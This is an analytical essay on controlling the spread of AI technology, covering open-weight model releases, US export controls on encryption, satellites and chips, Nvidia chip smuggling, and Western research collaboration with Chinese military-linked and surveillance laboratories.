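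Chinese models are also far cheaper. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Claude Fable 5, about 14 times as much. In early June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so this overstates China's share of the whole market.

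American firms are adopting Chinese open models too. A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report found that companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

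These recommendations concern who supplies a model. They may be easier to enforce than conditions on who receives it, because the American government can inspect its own contractors but not people who download a file abroad. The report's examples show that substitution is practical for ordinary business use, but they are weaker evidence about attackers, who may need the abilities in which open models trail.

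### Losing users and gaining time

One argument for publishing weights is that developers who withhold them will lose users to rivals. Clegg expected the winning open standard to become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing and finance around the world. If American companies withhold their weights, a hospital in Nairobi that needs a model it can run itself will probably choose a Chinese one. The American developer will have lost that user without preventing misuse, because anyone can download the Chinese model.

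The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June strengthened this argument. The following Monday, shares in Z.ai's parent company rose more than 30% after it released GLM-5.2, and the company contrasted its approach with models that can suddenly become unavailable. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Fortune that companies and governments would explore alternatives, including Chinese open models. These customers value open weights because nobody can take them away, but a mistaken release is so serious for the same reason.

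But the shutdown can't explain much of the switch to Chinese models, because they already led on OpenRouter that month. Price probably explains more. Even if the argument is right, a developer doesn't have to publish its most dangerous model. The Nairobi hospital needs a model good enough for scheduling and medical records, and an American company could publish one while withholding a model that can break into corporate networks. Meta, Google and OpenAI all argued in July for keeping open weights legal, and nothing prevents them from competing by publishing less dangerous models.

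For the most capable models, the main reply is that even a few months can matter for defence. Ball argues that a government can use the most advanced models to see what many more people, including malicious ones, will soon be able to do. In 2025 he estimated that an ability that was expensive then would cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, which would leave little time to prepare.

Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker needs three months to repair it, and open models are five months behind. The repair arrives two months before attackers can find the flaw with an open model. If the model's developer had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had three months to exploit the flaw. If the repair takes a year, attackers will have time to exploit the flaw whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The slow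 repairs to open-source software under Project Glasswing suggest that such delays are common.

A developer can also choose who gets the model before it publishes the weights. It could first give access to hospitals, software maintainers and security firms through a trusted access programme, then publish once they have repaired the most serious software flaws. It should set the conditions for publication in advance, so that it can't use safety as an excuse to delay indefinitely and protect its sales. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, waiting longer achieves little. But the developer should test the rival's model first, because exaggerated benchmark scores could persuade it to publish something more dangerous than anything already available.

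## What export controls on other dual-use technologies achieved

Governments have much more experience than AI developers in denying technology to particular recipients. The United States restricted foreign access to encryption software in the 1990s, commercial satellites from 1999 and advanced chips from 2022. The third premise of the case for choosing by recipient is that denying recipients a technology reduces what they can do, and the results of these controls are the best available evidence on whether this is true.

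### Four outcomes of a refusal

An export control achieves denial if the refused country goes without the technology for as long as the technology matters. It achieves delay if the country gets an equivalent later than it otherwise would have. It can also raise the cost, so that the country pays more or gets less for the same money, or backfire by making the country develop its own version sooner. One control can have several of these effects. For example, a country refused chipmaking technology might lose three years and spend twice as much, but end up with a chip industry it would not otherwise have built.

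Comparing a country's production before and after an export control cannot show whether the control sped it up or held it back. Suppose its factories make 100,000 advanced chips in the year a ban begins and 300,000 three years later. The ban sped them up if they would otherwise have made only 150,000 that year because local buyers preferred imports, but it held them back if they would have made 600,000 with foreign machines.

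Stockpiling also distorts the comparison. Buyers who expect a ban buy early, so their purchases fall afterwards even if they have everything they need. The real shortage appears only when the stock runs out. Better studies compare companies or products affected by the control with similar ones that were not.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. Before 1996, the US government classed software with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A home computer of 2004 could try every 40-bit key in under two weeks.

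In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. It allowed exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to add a feature that would let someone other than the user recover the key. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that could break 56-bit encryption.

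Foreign programmers could write stronger encryption software from published mathematics. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey sponsored by industry, which wanted the controls lifted, found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. A government or criminal who wanted encryption could therefore get it from other countries, though the count does not measure how good the products were.

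Ordinary people mostly used whatever encryption came with their browser, and outside the United States that was often the weak export version. The controls therefore probably gave intelligence services a few more years of easily readable traffic, much of it from people of no interest to them. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

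Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, also challenged the controls in court, because he would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence to publish his encryption program online. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, though judges in other cases disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that bills on encryption exports stalled in Congress.

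The US government relaxed its rules on encryption exports in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies now submitted products for review before sale and reported exports afterwards. The government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Restrictions now depended on the recipient rather than the product. This spared most harmless users, but it could deny little to a foreign army that could write its own software or download someone else's.

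### Satellites after 1999

A communications satellite weighs several tonnes and only a few companies can build one, so it should be much easier to control than software. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had advised Chinese engineers on launch failures, and a congressional committee concluded that such advice could improve China's missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999. American companies then needed arms-export approval even to discuss technical details with customers in allied countries.

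By commonly quoted industry figures, the American share of satellite-making revenue fell from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to a little over 40% in the mid-2000s. American manufacturers blamed the export controls. They could point to the French company Alcatel Space, which designed satellites without controlled American parts and sold them to Chinese operators.

But the share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Two large American-built satellite telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, had raised revenue in the late 1990s and then went bankrupt. Orders slumped after the telecoms boom, and a weak euro made European satellites cheaper. Comparing foreign and American customers could settle the dispute. If the controls caused most of the decline, American manufacturers should have lost many more orders abroad, where they needed approval, than at home.

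The controls denied China American satellites, but China bought French ones and built its own. In 2007 it launched one it had built for Nigeria. China had been developing satellites for decades, so its progress is weak evidence that the controls sped up that work. It is harder to establish whether they slowed China's missile development, which was their original purpose. In 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more permissive list but still barred sales to China.

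### Chips and shifting thresholds

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the export to China of chips above a certain performance level and the machines that make them. CEPA's *Export Controls* quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as wanting to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The first threshold combined a chip's computing speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, which had slower links. A year later the department dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the new rule, scores about 2,400.

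| Date | US policy | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits based on computing speed and link speed | Sold the H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits based mainly on computing speed | Sold the slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Lost billions of dollars on unsold stock |
| Summer 2025 | Government agreed to license the H20 | Could sell the H20 again |
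| December 2025 | President Trump announced that he would allow the H200 | Could sell a chip far above the 2023 limit, but Beijing kept it out |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Announced a halt to all sales to China |

According to The Wire China, Nvidia lobbied for the H200 decision by warning that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, could soon meet world demand. The reversals make the policy hard to evaluate because no set of rules lasted long enough to show its full effect. They also gave Chinese buyers good reason to stockpile and to avoid depending on American suppliers even when Washington allowed sales.

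### What the controls did to companies and developers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful study of the cost to sellers. It compares American companies that supplied Chinese organisations on US control lists with other American exporters to China of similar size and in the same industry. The comparison runs from three years before each listing to three years after.

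Affected suppliers became 50% to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Some probably feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. The suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their shares fell by 2.5% more than overall market movements would predict, an average loss in market value of $857 million each and about $130 billion in total. These figures are not annual costs.

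The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers from other countries earned more. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, sold the listed companies more equipment until its government restricted exports several years later. The control therefore cut these companies off from American products much more than from the technology. Crosignani and colleagues studied listings up to 2022, so their results mostly predate the broad chip rules and may understate what a control can do once allies join it.

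There is little evidence so far for the common objection that lost sales leave American companies less to spend on research. The affected suppliers reduced their staff but did not significantly cut capital spending, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an analysis of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation from the chip controls.

Controls can also reduce the flow of knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in fields that US policy restricted with those in other fields. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, while applications from Chinese inventors and other foreigners showed no significant decline. Some of the fall may only mean that American companies saw no point in patenting products they could no longer sell there.

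*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese developers reacted to major US policy events. It counts how often, in the weeks around each event, people on GitHub copied language-model projects in order to modify them. Copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The rise for Chinese projects is small, about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and was largest around controls on computing power. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

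This fits the theory that refusal speeds up alternatives, but Jin and colleagues present it as an association. China's government had been promoting open-source software and self-reliance for years, and the AI boom was under way in both countries. A copied project also doesn't show that anyone built a better model.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

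Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang had a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive and did not report it to Nvidia's board. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments, its staff thought Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company.

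Warning signs had appeared much earlier. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) uses New York Times reporting to describe how Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Three weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, and four days earlier, a newly formed Singapore company had taken ownership of Megaspeed. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. After Nvidia put it on the no-sale list in June 2025, it reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

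McGuire helped design the chip controls and wants them tightened, while Huang's company profits from looser ones. The main factual question is how many chips went to China, and neither can answer it because Huang gave the senators no figure. Whatever investigators find about Megaspeed, any seller ought to ask who is paying when a buyer with $33 million in assets orders billions of dollars of equipment.

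Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in foreign data centres. The vast majority of the Nvidia chips available to Moonshot AI were outside China and were vital to training its Kimi K3 model, according to The Information, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The November 2026 chip rule restricts this by requiring a licence once companies headquartered in China get more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 H100s, from one data centre or a linked group. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government saw a risk of diversion. A Chinese company could still try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers.

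### How much computing China lacks

The newest estimates show a large shortfall in China's domestic chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's range of uncertainty. The gap in real performance is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature.

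Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's usable domestic supply that year, it would reach only 11%.

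The next constraint is the processor. The Chinese factories that serve Huawei cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and they fit about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer. China probably won't have its own version of those machines until after 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the institute's work, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until then.

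These comparisons overstate China's overall disadvantage, because Huawei is only one of its sources. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of market data, attributes 28% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026 to Huawei and 34% to Nvidia. The Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that the company's share there fell to zero. Estimates of Huawei's output also vary. For 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make 200,000 advanced chips, while Nvidia's lobbying report put Huawei's sales alone at 1 million. Nvidia had a reason to give a high estimate, but even a million Huawei chips would have been a small fraction of Nvidia's output that year.

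### Whether Chinese progress proves that the controls failed

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models despite the export controls on chips. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, pointed out that Tencent ran a large model on H20 chips, which it could buy legally, and argued that more efficient methods had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

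Supporters reply that nobody should have expected the controls to stop China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. Supporters also say that much of China's progress relied on American technology. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia H800s, Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad, and Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's answers.

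The reply is right that a Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips is weak evidence of what China could do without them. But it also implies that the controls in force leaked badly, so it is a better defense of a stricter policy than of the one Washington had. It could also become impossible to refute if supporters credit the controls whenever China lags and blame a loophole whenever it catches up.

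The changes of late 2026 are a fairer test. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if American developers stopped distillation completely. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, the supporters will look right. But observers may not be able to tell whether the tighter limits on rented chips or those on distillation mattered more, because they arrived within a few months of each other. If the gap stays the same while Chinese developers rely on domestic chips, the critics will have a much stronger case.

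The evidence so far suggests that US export controls both helped and hurt Huawei. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have ignored it, while restricting exports of chipmaking machines and memory limited how many chips Huawei could make for them. Beijing also kept Nvidia out, even after Washington had approved sales of the H200, so offering to resume sales may not undo the development that refusing them set off.

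### When controls worked

The cases differ in how many suppliers existed, whether allies cooperated, whether the item was physical, and how long the country denied it needed to develop a replacement. The most advanced chip-printing machines come closest to the ideal case for export controls. ASML is the only company that makes them, the Dutch government has refused to let China have them since 2019, each one is about the size of a bus, and China has been unable to build its own for years. China had time to buy many of ASML's older machines because the Dutch restricted those much later.

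| Technology | Few suppliers? | Allied agreement? | Physical item? | Slow to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No | Partial | No | No |
| Commercial satellites | Yes, but several in Europe | No | Yes | Years, unless bought in Europe |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but small and rentable | Years |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | One | Yes | Yes | More than a decade |
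| Hosted models | At the frontier | Not from China | The servers are | Months |
| Published weights | No, anyone can copy them | Irrelevant after release | No | No need |

Allies' commercial interests can also undermine agreement on export controls, as Greece showed when it approved a spyware export under EU rules. In economic models, allies have little incentive to impose controls if they consider only their own prosperity. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds that even the United States has no reason to impose them unless it gives weight to national security.

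Hosted models meet some of these conditions. A few companies, nearly all American, sell the most capable ones, so denying a customer access to them requires little help from allies. A host that discovers fraud can also close the customer's account, whereas a smuggled Nvidia chip keeps working after the seller finds out. But resellers can pass on access without moving anything across a border, and a customer distilling the model can keep its answers to train another one. Most importantly, a refused customer can replace a hosted model within months by waiting for a Chinese developer to release one about as good.

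Only a few parties hold unpublished weights, but the weights are a file, and one theft could put a copy permanently beyond the reach of controls. This is why the short-lived American control on weights required recipients to store them securely. Published weights resemble encryption software more than chips, except that the recipient doesn't have to write the program.

How quickly a refused customer can replace a hosted model depends partly on the chip controls. A Chinese developer short of computing power will take longer to train a replacement, or will serve fewer customers once it has. An American developer's refusal to supply a foreign intelligence agency might therefore delay the agency by five months while Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and by nine or more if they can't.

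## Research collaboration with institutions in authoritarian states

Controls on chips and models do not cover everything researchers share when they collaborate. A customer who buys access to a model gets its answers, but a research partner may also get unpublished methods, a look at a model before its release, training for its students, and the prestige of a well-known co-author.

Once a paper is online, a hospital in Leeds and a weapons laboratory in Changsha can both read it, so refusing to work with the laboratory doesn't keep the published results from it. But papers seldom describe failed attempts, and reading one is no substitute for working with the researchers for a year. Researchers can still withhold that experience from a partner, along with early access to a model and the use of a respected name.

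Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, estimated how much Chinese researchers benefit from working with Americans. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made joint research with China riskier and harder to fund. The economists compared Chinese researchers who had worked a lot with Americans but never with Europeans to others who had done the reverse. Although both groups could still read American papers, the policy reduced the yearly citations of those who had worked with Americans by an estimated 6%, and their papers in top journals by about 9%.

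The loss of top-journal papers was four times what the Americans' share of the authorship would predict. Losing one American from a team of four meant losing roughly a whole paper instead of the predicted quarter. The Americans may have brought money or equipment as well as know-how, and the figure for AI could be different because the study covers all of science. But the result is hard to explain if published papers contain everything a researcher needs.

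### Papers with military and surveillance laboratories

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found nearly 37,000 English-language AI papers that European and Chinese researchers wrote together between 2017 and 2022. Almost half had British authors. More than 16,000 involved Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties to, according to Science|Business' *Europe still working with China on military and surveillance uses*. Only 87 involved the People's Liberation Army itself. A ban on all military-linked partners would therefore have stopped more than 180 papers for each one written with the army. Many of those papers were about medical AI, though others were about topics such as target tracking.

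More recently, Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such risks, counted over 8,000 joint publications and collaborations between British researchers and Chinese military-linked institutions since 2020 (*Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology*, 2025). Nearly 400 were papers with a military university under US sanctions. According to Strider (2026), The Australian revealed in 2026 that researchers at several Australian universities had worked with scientists from institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science on papers about secure communications. Researchers at the same academy had helped build the military tool ChatBIT.

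Other joint work involves laboratories with ties to domestic surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarises an investigation of Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). Of the 11,000 papers the two have written since 2020, about 3,000 were with overseas researchers, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs*. SAIRI's director is a senior scientist from the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. A $13 million programme at Britain's University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and worked on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk.

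One of the investigation's examples is much weaker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaTracker*, describe software that tracks laboratory mice and sorts their behaviour into categories such as digging and grooming, but the investigation presents it as a tool capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". The researchers suggest extending it to humans, but they adapted it from AlphaPose, which already tracked humans, so a police force would have little reason to start from the mouse version. The affiliations listed in the paper include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory but not SAIRI.

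Sometimes the problem is how researchers got their data. In February 2024 the journal Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine retracted 18 papers from China after a review found inconsistencies between the research and its consent documents. Some of the papers used DNA from minorities such as Tibetans, who may not feel free to refuse. Yves Moreau, an engineer at the University of Leuven in Belgium, had raised concerns nearly three years earlier. The researchers lost some credit through the retractions, but anyone who already had the data or methods could keep using them.

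### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. By January 2024 its leaders, including Satya Nadella, had debated the laboratory's future for at least a year, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft Debates What to Do With AI Lab in China*. The longer version of the same New York Times story, *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), reported that people had raised the idea of closing or moving the laboratory but that Microsoft's leaders supported keeping it. The company barred its researchers there from politically sensitive work and opened an outpost in Vancouver. The Financial Times had reported that 20 to 40 staff might move, according to JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*.

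Critics object to the laboratory's partners as well as its location. *Microsoft in China* notes that the laboratory worked on AI with universities linked to China's military industry, and attributes this to weak checks. Microsoft can choose different partners, but it has much less control over where its researchers go next. In 2015 four of them published ResNet, a design anyone could use, which made it practical to train much deeper image-recognition networks. Two of the four were Kaiming He, who later joined Facebook, and Jian Sun, who became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that the US government put on its Entity List in 2019.

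If Microsoft had closed the laboratory, these researchers would still have had their skills, and more of them might have gone straight to Chinese companies. Keeping it open gives Microsoft the first use of their work, but it also trains people whom those companies can hire. Limiting sensitive work and moving some staff is a reasonable compromise, because it restricts access to what Microsoft can still withhold. Microsoft still listed the laboratory among its research sites in May 2026.

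### Lists, visas and ethics boards

Since 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, has published a tracker that rates Chinese universities by risk, using signs such as defence laboratories and security credentials. The tracker has no legal force, but a university can consult it in minutes. Since the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research that involves an institution on its Section 1286 list. The list covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best civilian universities, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks.

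Lists help only if researchers can tell who they are working with. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* describes a study of 45 official Chinese defence laboratories that had worked with American institutions. Almost all the laboratories had dropped "defense" or "national defense" from their English names.

Governments also vet individuals. A 2020 US proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the military. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get clearance before they apply for a visa, so its test depends on subject as well as nationality.

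Ethics review boards can examine individual projects, but most exist to protect the people being studied. Under US federal rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore approve a gait-recognition study because the volunteers had consented to being filmed. Funders check grant recipients, but Chinese laboratories rarely receive Western grants directly, so these checks seldom cover them.

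In March 2026 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, provoked a backlash by using the wrong sanctions list. Its new rules linked to a US government tool that covered many more institutions than the law required the conference to exclude. Senior researchers resigned in protest and the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March China's largest federation for technology professionals said it would stop funding members' attendance. NeurIPS reversed the rule the same day, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It still excludes those on a narrower sanctions list, as it did before.

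Rejecting a paper doesn't keep knowledge from its authors, since other researchers are the ones who would have learned from it. The rule would mainly have denied Chinese researchers recognition and the chance to meet people. It would also have affected some American co-authors. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors from both American and Chinese institutions.

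Some refusals to collaborate are meant mainly as condemnation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the German physics laboratory DESY banned joint publications with Russian and Belarusian institutions. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, later decided not to renew its agreements with institutes in the two countries, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), which opposes such measures. Particle physics is of little immediate use to an army, so these measures probably did more to express disapproval than to weaken Russia's forces.

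### One study under two rules

Suppose a computer scientist in Leeds wants to work with a medical school in Shanghai to study whether software that reads chest scans makes more mistakes for rural patients than for urban ones. The medical school belongs to a university whose materials school has a laboratory that works on missile parts. Kharon reported such a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

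A rule that judges partners by institution would block the study. This wouldn't hinder the missile laboratory, which has no use for error rates in chest scans, but patients would lose a check on software that may be misreading their scans. Under a rule that judges each project separately, Leeds would consider what the Shanghai team would gain that it couldn't get from the published paper. The statistical methods are already in textbooks. The riskiest part might be a student's six-month visit to Leeds with access to a powerful computing cluster, but Leeds could limit that access to work on the study.

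Now suppose the researchers want to test whether a facial recognition system is as accurate on Uyghur faces as on Han Chinese ones. If it is less accurate on Uyghur faces, making it fairer would also make it better at tracking Uyghurs. A project reviewer should refuse to help with this even if the partner has no military ties, because governments have used such systems against protesters. A rule that only restricts listed institutions would allow the work at any other university.

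| Study | Partner | Rule by institution | Rule by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest scans | University with a missile laboratory | Refuses | Allows, with limits on computing |
| Chest scans | University with no military ties | Allows | Allows |
| Uyghur faces | University with a missile laboratory | Refuses | Refuses |
| Uyghur faces | University with no military ties | Allows | Refuses |

The project rule works better in this example because we know facts that a real reviewer might not. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, at least five schools hold licences that recognise their work on military-quality research and products, so the separation between departments may be less clear than it looks to a reviewer in Leeds. A project can also change after approval. Reviewing every joint project closely would be expensive, but a university could use a list to decide which projects need close review. It could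 refuse the missile laboratory outright, allow the medical school under conditions, and review any study of identifying or tracking people, whoever the partner is.

### What the China Initiative cost

The China Initiative is the best-studied example of broad suspicion of research ties. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted two dozen. Many cases concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions, not espionage. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the Science journals, saw very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China.

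Aghion and colleagues counted 99,000 American researchers who had worked with Chinese colleagues in 2018. Even if everyone prosecuted was guilty and belonged to that group, about one in 4,000 people under suspicion would be an offender.

The Initiative ended in February 2022, at least in name. Its effects are hard to separate from those of related policies, particularly the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations that also began in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers life scientists, while *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more widely.

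| Study | Researchers affected | Comparison group | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists who had worked with China | US life scientists who had worked with other countries | 2.1% of papers, 10.1% of citations |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | US scientists who had worked only with other countries | 17.5% of annual federal funding |
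| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans | Chinese researchers who had worked with Europeans | 6% of citations, about 9% of top-journal papers |

The pandemic also disrupted work with China, but Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019. Li and colleagues found that scientists who moved to new topics lost less funding on average, although moving did not protect junior scientists or those of Asian descent.

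Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities in the Initiative's last months. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Xie and colleagues warn that people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. Relatively few scientists had moved back to China. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

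The Initiative also hurt Chinese science. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that without it, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, though China's output kept rising anyway. The average loss per affected researcher was about as large on the American side, so slowing Chinese science, which some officials might count as a success, also set back American researchers.

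It is unclear whether the pressure fell on the fields that worried officials. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. However, China's purely domestic research was growing quickly, so the share could fall without a drop in the number of joint papers. Li and colleagues followed individual American scientists and found that those who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics.

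Institutions that were refused collaboration also found other partners. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, looked at seven Chinese universities with close defence ties that the United States had put on its Entity List by the end of 2020. The number of papers they wrote with Americans fell after 2019, while the number written with other Chinese institutions and other countries kept growing. The study is preliminary and does not establish that the listings caused the change.

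These harms came from investigations that left many scientists unsure what was forbidden. A rule that names particular laboratories and explains how to disclose a partnership might frighten fewer people, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

### Safety research

The case for contact is strongest in AI safety, because a mistake in one country could harm people in others. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that cutting scientific ties would also make it harder for the United States to judge how advanced Chinese research is.

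China now has AI safety institutions that foreign counterparts can talk to. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association includes Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. China was absent when safety institutes from nine countries and the EU first met as a network in November 2024.

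Much safety knowledge spreads without any contact between institutions. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that an official Chinese report on AI security cites a study by German researchers of ways to get around models' safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its own assessments of severe risks, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Joint work is therefore most useful for sharing what papers omit, such as failed tests and near misses.

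The claim that contact builds trust has less support. The state-run Xinhua Silk Road reported that Chinese scientists attended safety meetings in Venice in 2024 and Singapore in 2025, but their attendance doesn't show that any developer released a model more carefully as a result.

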